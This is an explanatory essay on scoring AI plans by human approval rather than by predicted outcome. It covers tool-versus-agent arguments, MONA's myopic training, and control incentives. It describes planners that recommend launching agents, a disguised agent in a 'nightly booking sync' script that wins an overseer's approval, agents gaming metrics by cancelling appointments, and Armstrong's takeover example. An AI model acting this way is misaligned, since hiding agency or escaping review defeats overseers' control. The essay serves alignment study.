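# Judging plans by human approval instead of by predicted outcomes to avoid delegation to agents

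## What does it mean to score a plan by approval instead of by outcome?

Approval-based planning is a proposal for getting useful plans from a capable AI system without having it search for whatever produces the best results. The system ranks each plan by the rating it predicts a human overseer would give it, on reflection and before anyone acts on it. The more obvious method is to estimate what would happen if someone carried out each plan and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. Approval-based planning comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, where researchers have discussed it since 2014. It is appealing partly because an unrestricted search for results may favor launching a second system that acts on its own, since an agent that reacts to events will often achieve more than a fixed list of instructions.

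### Planners, plans and agents

A *planner* is a system that takes a problem and returns a *plan*, which is a description of actions for someone or something to carry out. An *agent* chooses actions, performs them, looks at what happened, and then chooses again.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to distinguish tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The program scores several routes on distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and stops. The driver can take the route, change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. He described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximize a parameter P, given the existing data D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A would probably lead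 to and which other actions score well, while an agent executes A. On this account, the difference has little to do with intelligence, because both perform the same calculation. A programmer who can separate the two steps can turn an agent into a planner by replacing the second step with a summary for the user.

The distinction is harder to maintain once the plan itself can call for an agent. Suppose a hospital asks a planner how to cut its waiting times. The planner might return fifteen changes to the staff rota. It might instead recommend installing an autonomous scheduling system with authority over the rota. This is *delegation*, a plan step that hands the remaining work to an agent that chooses its own further actions. Or the planner might recommend making one change, giving it the new figures on Monday, doing whatever it then advises, and repeating the process. This is *re-invocation*,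 a plan step that calls the planner again. The repeated calls together act like an agent, even though each call only produces text.

"Step" has two meanings in this literature. In a written plan, a step is one item on the list. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training, uses a stricter definition, in which a step ends when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could use in deciding what to do next. By this definition, writing a long email is one step, and reading the reply begins another. A planner that writes out all fifteen rota changes in one go has taken one step, although the hospital staff would count fifteen. The two meanings coincide only when the planner proposes one item, waits for a response and then proposes the next.

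The *overseer* is whoever supplies the rating: one person, a group, or a panel that uses AI systems to help it judge.

### The two scoring rules

Let $P$ be the set of candidate plans. An *outcome-scored planner* picks

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\text{results of } p)\,\right]$$

where $U$ puts a value on whatever happens after someone carries out $p$. An *approval-scored planner* picks

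$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(p)\,\right]$$

where $R(p)$ is the rating the overseer would give $p$ before anyone carries it out.

Both rules require a search, and both planners could use the same model of the world, but they predict different quantities. The outcome rule takes an expectation over what the world might do, while the approval rule takes one over what the overseer might say.

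Outcomes still matter when plans are scored by approval, because a sensible overseer should give a higher rating to a plan they expect to turn out better. But the ranking now depends on the overseer's forecast instead of the planner's. If the planner and overseer had the same evidence, values and time to think, both scoring rules would choose the same plan. The rules can choose different plans when the planner foresees something the overseer would miss, or when the rating depends on something other than expected results, such as how persuasively the plan is written.

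### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the approval rule in December 2014 using two characters, a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this behaviour "approval-directed" and contrasted it with goal-directed behaviour, in which the system picks the action that best serves an objective.

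Arthur is an agent in the sense above because he acts on his choice. A planner's action is handing over a particular plan, and the same rule applies to it.

Hugh does not have to see most of the actions. In the simplest version that Christiano described, Arthur has a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Arthur uses it to predict how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano worried that Hugh's priorities might change if he reflected for a very long time, whereas a few hours of thought under normal conditions would be easier to predict and less likely to change him.

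In chess, an Arthur scored by outcome plays the move most likely to win, while an Arthur scored by approval plays the move Hugh would judge best after studying the position. Computers have solved every chess ending with up to seven pieces on the board. One of the forced wins they found, with king, rook and knight against king and two knights, takes 262 moves, which grandmasters understand no better than beginners do. Suppose Arthur calculates that a strange knight retreat wins in such a position and that a natural rook check only draws. After his afternoon of study, Hugh would rate the retreat 0.2 and the check 0.7. Arthur would play the retreat if scored by outcome, but under approval he plays the check and gives up a win he had found. Hugh's ability therefore limits how well Arthur can play, unless Hugh gets help. If Hugh looked the position up in the database of solved endings, he would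 approve of the retreat without understanding it, so Arthur's play depends a good deal on what the overseer may consult.

Christiano's main reason for accepting this limit is that actions are far easier to judge than futures. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay of his on Arbital, compares his rule with maximizing a utility function, and considers what "on reflection" would have to mean in each case. To say how good an entire future is, possibly billions of years of it, a person might first need to learn more than humanity now knows and become much wiser, whereas to rate an action well enough to guide an AI, the person only needs to know what the AI knows. In his example, one of two boxes holds a diamond, and a long enough investigation would reveal which. But for an approval-directed system to choose well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond,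 given the evidence and thinking time that the system has. If the overseer uses at least that much of both, predicting the overseer's answer guides the system as well as directly predicting where the diamond is.

The argument is sound, but it depends on the condition in its last step, that the overseer knows what the agent knows. In the chess position, Hugh's rating is wrong because he doesn't know what Arthur knows. Christiano hoped that AI assistants could keep the overseer as well informed as the system under review, but he treated whether they can as an open question.

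How Hugh uses the rating scale also matters, because maximizing expected approval leads to sensible caution only if the ratings reflect how bad the bad outcomes are. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur risks a collapse to save a few minutes. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour has 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

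### What the overseer rates, when, and to what end

"Judging plans by human approval" covers several designs, because it leaves open three decisions that people often run together.

An overseer can rate a result, a whole plan or a single step. In Christiano's design, the agent, Arthur, looks for his overseer Hugh's ratings of individual actions. This gives a search fewer ways to mislead Hugh, because only an action that misleads him by itself can win undeserved approval. If Hugh rated long sequences as wholes, the search might find one whose parts combine to mislead him. But a whole plan shows the overseer how the parts fit together, while a single step may look harmless or pointless out of context. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. In the discussion under a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah on the same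 work, one suggestion is that a step for an AI that operates a computer should bundle perhaps a hundred small actions, since rating every click would be too fine.

A separate question is whether a plan is judged before or after its results are known. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) illustrates the difference with an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. One version learns from the returns that followed its decisions, so it comes to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. Another version imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. Evaluating in foresight can take a lot of work. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah would let the overseer hear the system's own explanation, run a prediction market or spend thousands of hours researching what an action might lead to. They rule out only checking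 what actually happened and rating the action accordingly.

Some cases fall in between. The same discussion includes a recommendation that the overseer of a computer-using AI should see the immediate effect of each action, because that seems safe and catches silly mistakes such as opening the wrong link. Cases differ in their *outcome dependence*, the degree to which an approval rating is based on results the system achieved. It is zero when a committee judges a plan before anyone carries it out. It is close to total when the committee waits for the year's profits and rates the plan by those, which makes approval scoring effectively the same as outcome scoring.

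The remaining decision is how to use the ratings. One option is selection, in which a finished system writes, say, twenty plans, the highest-rated one goes forward, and the system doesn't change. The other is training, in which each rating adjusts the system so that its next plans score higher. A later design of Christiano's uses training. The system usually acts without review, but with small probability it sends a description of its proposed action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1 with help from automated assistants. Training pushes the system towards actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them.

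Choosing among plans by approval doesn't determine how those plans were produced. If a company trains its plan-writer on profits and then has a committee choose among the plans, optimization for profit has already shaped everything the committee reads. Ought describes the reverse arrangement, in which the system imitates choices humans make in foresight and a separate predictor of long-term metrics picks among the options that look about equally good. Both arrangements involve human approval, but actual or predicted results still influence the plan chosen, through training in the first and through the final selection in the second.

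In training, unlike in selection, a reward earned later can also strengthen the earlier steps that led to it. Even if an overseer judges every step in foresight, the training algorithm can still pass later ratings back to earlier steps. *Myopic optimization* prevents this by training each step only on the reward for that step.

### A short history

Karnofsky's tool AI of 2012 is the usual starting point, though it scores options by predicted outcome and relies on a person to read the output before anything happens. Christiano's 2014 essay moved human judgement into the ranking itself. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought made a related case for *process-based supervision*, which means training or selecting a system on judgements of its steps rather than on the results of those steps. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes such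 systems as built from task breakdowns that humans can understand. Karnofsky took up the idea, citing Stuhlmüller and Byun but crediting mainly Christiano, and Steven Byrnes worked through Karnofsky's version in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (the second half of the title is a later addition). In this version, the AI thinks in isolation and proposes a step, and human auditors judge a sample of the proposals without executing them. In January 2025 the Google DeepMind group published MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. *Non-myopic approval* is an overseer's rating of a step that takes account of its expected later usefulness. The discussion under the group's post confirms that this is the idea Byrnes had described and traces it back to Christiano. The paper added a formal statement of the idea and the group's own experiments.

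## Why would a planner scored on outcomes recommend building an agent?

A planner scored on outcomes can recommend building an agent because "Launch an agent and give it this goal" is one of the plans it can rank. If agents tend to get better results than lists of instructions do, that plan will tend to rank highest, even if the planner has no desires.

### What an agent adds to a plan

A fixed plan sets every action in advance, while an agent can choose its actions as it learns more. Suppose a hospital wants to hold an extra clinic on Tuesday or Thursday, but engineers will take the scanner away on one of those days, and each day is equally likely. A plan that fixes the day now has a 50% chance of being right, while an agent that phones the engineers on Monday will pick the right day every time.

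More generally, let $a$ be an action, $s$ the facts that the planner does not yet know, and $U$ the value of the result. Then

$$\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,U(a,s)\,\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\max_{a} \; U(a,s)\,\right]$$

The left side is the best a planner can do by fixing the action now, and the right side is what an agent can get by learning $s$ first. The right side is never smaller, because the agent can always ignore $s$ and take the fixed action. This comparison favors agents, since it assumes that the agent pursues the same $U$ as the planner, chooses well and loses nothing by waiting.

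Small advantages of this kind add up over a long project. Suppose the hospital wants all its outpatient bookings on one shared list, and the best fixed plan has 20 steps. Each step has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, and the project fails if any step fails. The plan then succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An agent working through the same steps could notice when one has failed and try it once more, with the same 95% chance. A step would then fail only if both attempts failed, with probability $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, so the project would succeed with probability $0.9975^{20}$, or about 95%. If success is worth 100 points, the planner gives the fixed plan 36 and the agent 95.

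The agent doesn't have to be very good for this to work:

| Who carries out the 20 steps | Chance that each step works in the end | Chance that the project works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, no retries | 95% | 36% |
| Agent that notices every failure and retries once | 99.75% | 95% |
| Agent that notices only half of its failures | 97.4% | 59% |
| Clumsier agent, 78% per attempt, that notices every failure | 95.2% | 37% |

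The benefit of retrying depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. If a step failed because the head of cardiology refused to give up her list, asking again will probably fail too. In that case, an agent gains little unless it can try a different approach.

The score also omits any harm that the outcome measure doesn't capture. Suppose the hospital measures how quickly new patients get onto the shared list, and the agent has a 10% chance of discovering that it can make room by cancelling other patients' follow-up appointments. The agent still scores 95, or slightly more if the cancellations help the project.

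A planner could write retries into the plan itself, with a rule such as "If a step fails, try it once more." In this example, that rule would capture the whole gain, and few people would worry about a member of staff following it. Written rules stop being enough when the right response depends on what went wrong. If each step could turn out in ten ways that called for different next moves, a complete plan for 20 steps would have to cover $10^{20}$ sequences of events, which nobody could write or read. "Launch an agent and tell it to get the bookings onto one list" covers all of those sequences in one line, because the agent would choose each move as events unfolded. So a planner that considers short plans before long ones, or has a limit on the length of its output, may easily find the one-line plan and never reach the written-out one.

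The agent also keeps computing after the planner has finished. A planner that gets one minute per question could launch an agent that runs for a week, which is about ten thousand times as long. The planner does not have to foresee what the agent will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky's 2012 essay criticised. His *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) notes that people can have the chess computer Deep Blue win games without knowing its exact moves. Similarly, a planner could predict that a good agent would probably finish the booking project, even if the planner had not worked out how, and this is often much easier than planning the project itself.

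### The planner as a resource

In many cases the most capable agent available would be a modified version of the planner. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this point in *Tools versus agents* (2012), a response to Karnofsky. A tool AI that lists plans for reaching a goal will consider everything its users have available, including a superintelligent AI, so Armstrong expected plans such as "create an AI with these motivations" to rank at the top. His *Tools want to become agents* (2014) argued that for almost any goal the best plan would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and that this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. The plan might not be obvious, since it could involve copying the AI's software into some other design, or a complicated scheme that produces an agent as a side effect.

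In one of Armstrong's examples, a tool is asked to prevent human suffering. It has to summarise its plans for the people who will choose among them, and a summary counts as good if humans in the future would agree that it was good. The top plan under this rule could be to turn the tool into an agent that takes over the world and rewires human minds to agree. The summary would promise to cure everyone and give each of them a pony. The agreement comes after the plan has run, so it is an outcome like any other, even though the example may look like a failure of human approval. Controlling the people whose agreement counts is a reliable way to get it, and an agent could control them in a way that a sheet of instructions could not.

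Re-invocation raises a plan's score in the same way. Armstrong argued that any plan will work better if the AI oversees it, so plans that bring people back for more advice will rank higher. If the hospital's staff consult the planner after every booking step, they can get the same 95% as with the agent, without launching one. Armstrong wrote that "The AI may have no preferences, but its plans will have preferences" about how people use the AI later.

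He also thought a tool would favour plans that people could not or would not stop. In his example, a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on would score badly because the users would realise something was wrong after one or two murders and stop, so the plan would achieve little. By the same reasoning, a plan that launches an agent at the first step scores well, because the later steps no longer need the users' cooperation.

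Armstrong's 2014 post goes further than this argument requires when it suggests that the tool might be "motivated to mislead us" about what its plan would do. A commenter on the 2012 post distinguished a planner that reports whichever plan would score highest if someone carried it out from one that chooses its report for its effect on readers. The first kind may still recommend an agent, but it would do so openly, because only the second kind has a reason to disguise anything.

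### Code that calls the model again

Armstrong assumed a superintelligent tool. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac tried to get a similar result in a thought experiment about a much weaker system, a language model with some tuning to make it answer questions. The model has excellent intuition but no wants or memory, and each pass through the network does the equivalent of at most about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model returns a short program.

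The program sends the model a prompt that describes a script for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow and requests a list of ideas. For each idea, it sends another prompt requesting code to carry it out. It then runs the code without anyone having read it. So the answer combines re-invocation with delegation.

The model can write this without any self-knowledge. Its command for calling itself is a plausible guess, because it has no information about how the user runs it, and its only evidence that it is a language model is the prompt. Veedrac's explanation is that the model has learned that language models can turn simple ideas into working code, and that a program that tries many ideas is an effective way to get paperclips. In the title, Veedrac identifies optimization as the danger and agents as the means by which it does damage.

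In the story, the user reads the program and declines to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders. Or one call to the model might have identified poor coordination among the scripts, and later calls might have rewritten the parent program, added a shared database and shut down the less organised branches. A self-improving tree of programs could then have spread across the local computers without the model itself becoming any smarter.

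The runaway ending is much harder to believe than the first program. Developers now routinely build systems that hand work to subagents, so it isn't surprising for a model to suggest one. The ending requires many calls, each with ten seconds of thought, to produce robust code and recover from one another's mistakes. Veedrac offers little support for this beyond remarking that a smart enough model would foresee program failures. But the case for delegation depends only on the first program being a better answer than the online order.

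Commenters also questioned whether Veedrac's model was really free of agency. One reader pointed out that a model trained on human writing predicts people who have wants and make plans, and that it can carry a plan forward by writing notes into its own prompt. Veedrac answered that training would rarely reward such behaviour and would often penalize it. Another reader objected to treating planning and acting as separate abilities, since carrying out a plan generally requires thinking too. That objection complicates the story but supports the case for delegation, because the need to think during execution is also a reason fixed plans do badly.

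Veedrac's user next forbids the model to call itself, because that would make it an agent. The model then recommends getting another model and giving it much the same prompt. The ban has removed the top-ranked plan, and the next one does nearly the same thing, so this can happen without anything resisting the ban.

Armstrong and Veedrac are asking what a system that only gives advice would recommend. Two other arguments concern which systems people end up with. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs become more driven and behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues on economic grounds that agents will outcompete tools. These arguments could both be true too, but the reasoning above doesn't depend on either.

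### When delegation does not win

The fixed plan scores higher if the agent is unreliable enough. In the booking example, an agent that succeeds on only 70% of its attempts finishes the project about 15% of the time, even if it notices every failure and retries once, so the planner would keep its list of 20 steps. But if the agent would finish the project 95% of the time once built, the planner could recommend building it even when the attempt to build it will probably fail. Suppose a failed attempt scores zero. Delegation then scores higher if the attempt has more than a 38% chance of working, because 38% of 95% is about 36%, which is the fixed plan's chance of finishing the project.

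An agent adds little on short, predictable tasks. If a task has three steps that each work 99% of the time, a fixed plan succeeds 97% of the time, and an agent that can retry failed steps nearly always succeeds. The fixed plan is still the better choice if the effort of setting up the agent outweighs that gain of about three percentage points.

A restrictive plan format can exclude delegation altogether. In the discussion under Armstrong's 2014 post, a sceptic remarked that someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not get the route to Timbuktu. This is true partly because Google Maps can only output routes to the place the user typed. Similarly, a hospital planner that could only output shift swaps could not recommend a scheduling agent, but it also could not recommend a new scanner, a shared booking list or most other things the hospital might want. If the format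 is free text or code, the designers have to recognise delegation however it is described, and Veedrac's example of the second model shows how easily a ban can miss a case.

The same sceptic proposed a simpler limit, telling the tool to do a finite task and stop. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. Stopping the computation does not limit what people later do with the hardware and software. The sceptic had a better answer for tasks that the tool carries out itself. An agent told to make a million paperclips and stop has disobeyed if it keeps making them. So a limit on the whole result could rule out some agents, if the score covers what happens after the millionth paperclip.

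Designers could also make the score subtract points for loss of control. In the booking example, the agent leads the fixed plan by about 59 points and has a 10% chance of cancelling follow-up appointments. For the agent to score below the fixed plan, the penalty for that harm would have to be more than about 590 points, or roughly six times what the whole project is worth. A penalty that large may be reasonable for a serious harm, but somebody has to think of the harm and set the penalty beforehand. A general penalty for any transfer of control would avoid the need to list every harm, and a flat 60 points for delegation would be enough here. Designers would then have to define delegation well enough for the penalty to apply when the agent arises as a side effect of something else. The 2014 discussion calls a related difficulty "the reduced impact problem" and treats it as unsolved.

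A planner may also fail to find the option of building an agent, even if it is the best plan available. Karnofsky described a tool that checks all possible actions, and Yudkowsky replied that no real planner works this way. Even for a Rubik's Cube, where a computer can check exactly what a sequence of moves does, nobody can compute the shortest solution for every position. On harder problems, he wrote, the AI's answer will depend partly on its utility function and partly on what it can easily invent with limited computing time.

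This protection probably wears off as planners improve. Yudkowsky says that proving 20 moves are always enough to solve the cube took 30 years of mathematical and programming work. He concludes that a planner able to beat humanity's results on such problems would need to do original computer science research and write its own code. A planner that already writes programs to solve parts of a problem would probably also consider writing one to do the whole job. Yudkowsky does not draw this last conclusion in the reply. He makes the broader point that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is only English until someone specifies it mathematically, and that the specifications people offer tend to have dangerous gaps.

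How often these conditions hold in practice is an open question. In the 2014 discussion, the defence of Armstrong's argument was that one can certainly construct a toy case where the tool's top plan is to become an agent, and that the question is how far it generalises. Another participant expected future tools to develop gradually from earlier tools that had not turned themselves into agents, and thought people would learn more from studying those tools than from speculating about undefined systems. But earlier tools such as route planners had narrow formats and no capable agents to call on, so their good record is weak evidence about planners without these limitations.

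### Plans on paper and planners in a loop

A planner that recommends building an agent has still only produced text, which people may feel they can deal with. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would form hypotheses about the world and estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one defender of the approach considered two ways of getting agency out of such an oracle (a system that only answers questions). People could run it in a loop, with software that feeds results back to it and acts on its answers, or ask it for plans. The defender thought the loop could easily produce dangerous agency, but was much less worried about asking only for plans.

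The commenter reasoned that an agent's outputs are dangerous because they have been selected to bring about a particular result, even if people try to prevent it. An oracle's answers meet a standard such as truth, which does not depend on what people intend to do next. If people respond differently, the outcome changes, and the oracle does not adjust its answers to restore it. The commenter also thought a dangerous agent becomes more likely as training rewards outcomes more, measures them over a longer period, and involves tighter feedback between the system and the world. A system trained for years on a company's share price would be at the high-risk extreme, and one trained on the accuracy of its answers would be near the low-risk extreme.

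The other person in the exchange thought that using the system only for plans was plausibly but not certainly safer. People often act directly on answers, and someone who asks an oracle what code to put into a robot may then put that code into the robot. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the difference between oracles and agents as one of degree. It counts a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, though one with less control over events and a narrower channel for acting on them.

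The defender is right about an oracle that answers questions of fact, but the argument is weaker for a planner scored on outcomes. Asking which plan would have the best results means asking the planner to select for results, and the truthful answer may be to launch an agent. If the planner only writes plans, a person still has to act on them, but how much that helps depends on the plan. Hospital staff who make fifteen rota changes by hand can stop after the third if patients start to complain. If the plan is to switch on a scheduling agent, the staff make one decision, and the agent then runs in its own loop.

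## Does scoring plans by approval remove the pressure to delegate?

Scoring plans by approval removes the built-in advantage that agents have when a planner ranks plans by their predicted results. But a plan to launch an agent can still get the highest rating if the overseer likes the idea or doesn't notice that the plan includes it.

### What happens to the agent's advantage

In the booking example, the plan to launch an agent scored 95 and the fixed list of 20 steps scored 36. The agent's whole lead of 59 points came from what it would do after launch, such as noticing that a step had failed and trying it again. The argument that approval scoring removes this lead runs as follows:

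1. An agent does better than a fixed plan because of what it does after someone launches it.
2. The overseer rates the plan before anyone launches anything, so the agent's later successes cannot raise the rating.
3. If the designers also train the planner on these ratings, they give the decision to launch no credit for rewards that arrive later.
4. The agent's later successes can therefore raise the plan's score only if the overseer foresees them and values them.

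The condition about later credit is easy to overlook. Suppose the overseer, the hospital's outpatient manager, rates the launch of an agent at 15 points because she distrusts agents. She then rates ten weekly progress reports at 8 points each because the bookings are going well. If the training algorithm adds all later ratings to the launch's own, the launch earns 15 + 80 = 95 points. The planner then learns to launch agents, although the manager never approved of launching one.

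A manager's rating depends on both whether she expects the agent to succeed and whether she approves of using it. A manager who thinks an agent would work through the list no better than her staff would rate it at about 36, so its real advantage would not affect her rating. Another manager might fully expect the agent to finish the project and still rate it at 15, because she doesn't want software moving patients' appointments unsupervised. A planner that scores plans by predicted outcomes would give the agent 95 in both hospitals, unless somebody had built the second manager's objection into the measure of success.

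### The training objective without later rewards

MONA turns the condition about later credit into a formula. Farquhar and colleagues compare their method with ordinary *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, $a$ an action open to the system there, $r(s_i, a)$ the immediate reward for that action, and $r_{i+1}, r_{i+2}, \ldots$ the rewards at later steps. The system's *policy*, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for

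$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a} \; \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^{2}\, r_{i+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r_{T}\big] \Big)$$

The first term is the reward for the current step. The sum adds the expected rewards from every later step through the last, $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. Launching the booking agent brings no reward that day. But if the agent's work brings in 95 points of reward over the following weeks, and $\gamma$ is 1, all 95 count toward the score for launching it.

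MONA drops the sum and puts the overseer's approval in its place:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a} \; \Big( r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a) \Big)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The launch has an immediate reward of zero, so its score equals the overseer's estimate. The planner can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits.

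A version between the two counts the actual rewards from a limited number of further steps and uses approval for everything after that. Suppose the planner acts once a day and training counts rewards from the next three days. An agent that needs three weeks to finish the bookings would get little credit beyond its rating, but one that finished within those three days would regain its full advantage. A short horizon therefore gives less protection against fast agents than against slow ones.

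### What a control incentive is

Farquhar and colleagues' main theorem about MONA concerns *control incentives*. Roughly, a system has a control incentive on something if it could earn more reward by using its action to influence that thing. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) starts with one part of this idea, which is whether a lecturer would want to use control over some variable if they were given it. The other part is whether the lecturer's real decision can affect the variable. A farmer would like to control the rain but has no control incentive on it, because the farmer's decisions can't change the weather.

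We can check both halves on a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change the opinions. It might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

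They fixed this by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then gains no reward by changing the user's opinions. It still has an incentive to choose posts with high predicted clicks, so it remains useful. Farquhar and colleagues describe this redesign as a special case of MONA that drops the reward from the environment and keeps only the prediction.

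Theorem 3.1 extends the analysis to a series of actions. When a MONA system takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive on the current state $s_i$ and on the two rewards for that step, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not on the later states $s_{i+1}, \ldots, s_T$ or the later rewards. A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on all of these states and rewards.

The proof follows the arrows from the action $a_i$ to the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from the action to the current state, through each later state, and on to the later rewards. Every reward on this path counts towards the score for $a_i$, so the system can gain by influencing anything along the way. In MONA, the only paths that end in a reward for $a_i$ are $a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r^I_i$ and $a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r^A_i$. The action can still change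 later states, but training does not count the later rewards in the score for $a_i$, so changing those states does not raise the score.

### Launching an agent

Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss delegation, so applying their theorem to it is an inference. If the action is launching the scheduling agent, the current state is a hospital with the agent switched on, and the later states include the bookings it moves, the steps it retries and the follow-up appointments it cancels. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a path of arrows runs from the launch through these states to the final reward, so the planner has an incentive to launch the agent for what it will do. Under MONA, the path ends at the manager's rating of the launch.

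MONA removes the advantage of re-invocation in the same way. A plan that includes "show me the new figures on Monday" gets no credit for the better advice the planner could give then. The manager may still rate such a plan highly, since looking at new figures is usually sensible.

The inference holds only if the rating arrives before the results. If the planner launches the agent and hears nothing until the agent finishes the bookings three weeks later, MONA's definition counts those three weeks as one step. The finished project is then part of the current state, so its reward is immediate. Delegation can therefore fit a long project into a single step and restore the agent's 95 points through $r^I$. To prevent this, designers would have to score the launch on its own and exclude the agent's results from the planner's reward.

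Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step too small to do unacceptable damage by itself, with a margin of safety. If a planner can launch agents, a single line of code may already be too large a step.

The theorem also applies only to the planner. If the hospital launches an agent trained on outcomes, that agent has its own control incentives over everything it can affect. MONA protects against this by making the launch less likely, but it has no effect on the agent after launch.

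### Three ratings of the same agent

How much less likely delegation becomes depends on the overseer. Suppose the outpatient manager agrees that the fixed list has a 36% chance of success and rates it at 36. The planner also considers launching the agent, which would succeed 95% of the time. The illustrative ratings below cover the three cases that matter.

| How the manager sees the agent | Fixed list | Agent | Plan chosen |
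|---|---|---|---|
| The plan proposes it openly, and she distrusts it | 36 | 15 | Fixed list |
| The plan proposes it openly, and she favours it | 36 | 85 | Agent |
| The plan hides it in a script, and she doesn't recognise it | 36 | 95 | Agent |

A manager who distrusts the agent starts from its 95% chance of success and takes off 80 points, because nobody could check what it was doing with patients' appointments. Any deduction of more than 59 points would put the fixed list ahead. The designers of an outcome-scored planner would have to set such a penalty beforehand. The clearest gain from approval scoring is that the manager can make the deduction when she reads the plan, even for a reason nobody thought of when they built the planner.

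A manager who favours the agent takes off only 10 points, and the planner recommends it. The scoring rule is working correctly here. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval exactly matches the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that is optimal by the original reward. So if the manager could foresee everything and cared only about bookings, the planner would again recommend the agent. The theorem does not show whether real overseers would favour agents, which depends on people and institutions.

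In the remaining case, the manager distrusts agents just as much but doesn't realise that she is looking at one. The plan contains a script called "nightly booking sync". She takes it for the 20 steps with a rule to retry failures, which would succeed about 95% of the time and wouldn't worry her, so she rates the plan at 95. But each time a step fails, the script prompts a language model for a next step and runs whatever code comes back. It is the agent that she would have rated at 15. A script that only retried failures would also get 95, so approval gives the planner no reason to choose one over the other. A search for high ratings can therefore turn up disguised agents even if nothing in the planner aims to deceive.

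The planner may still choose a disguised agent even if the manager usually spots the disguise, because it ranks plans by their expected rating. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance that she will recognise the agent and rate it at 15, and a 30% chance that she will miss it and rate it at 95. The expected rating is 39, which is still higher than the fixed list's. She would have to spot the agent about 74% of the time for the fixed list to win. But if she rated every disguised agent she found at −200, the fixed list would win if she spotted more than 20% of them. As with Christiano's bridge, the scale has to reflect how bad the bad cases are.

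### An incentive removed, not an action banned

In all three cases, the planner can still propose an agent. Approval scoring changes the score that proposal can get, whereas a ban would remove it from the list of options. The same distinction applies to control incentives. Everitt and colleagues point out that their definition ignores side effects, so the best policy may always affect something in a particular way even if the system has no incentive to control it. For instance, the redesigned recommender could still change its users' opinions, although it would gain nothing by doing so.

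*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) argues that removing an incentive can be enough to make a system safe. It considers things that are hard to specify correctly and easy to harm, such as a person's political beliefs. If such things are stable enough to withstand undirected influence, a system with no systematic incentive to change them is safe, even if it sometimes changes them.

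That assumption is poor for agents, though reasonable for political beliefs. A post that accidentally nudges a reader's opinion is one of many influences on it, and later ones may cancel it out. But an agent that someone launches by accident keeps working towards its own goal, so the fact that the planner wasn't aiming for the result no longer protects anyone.

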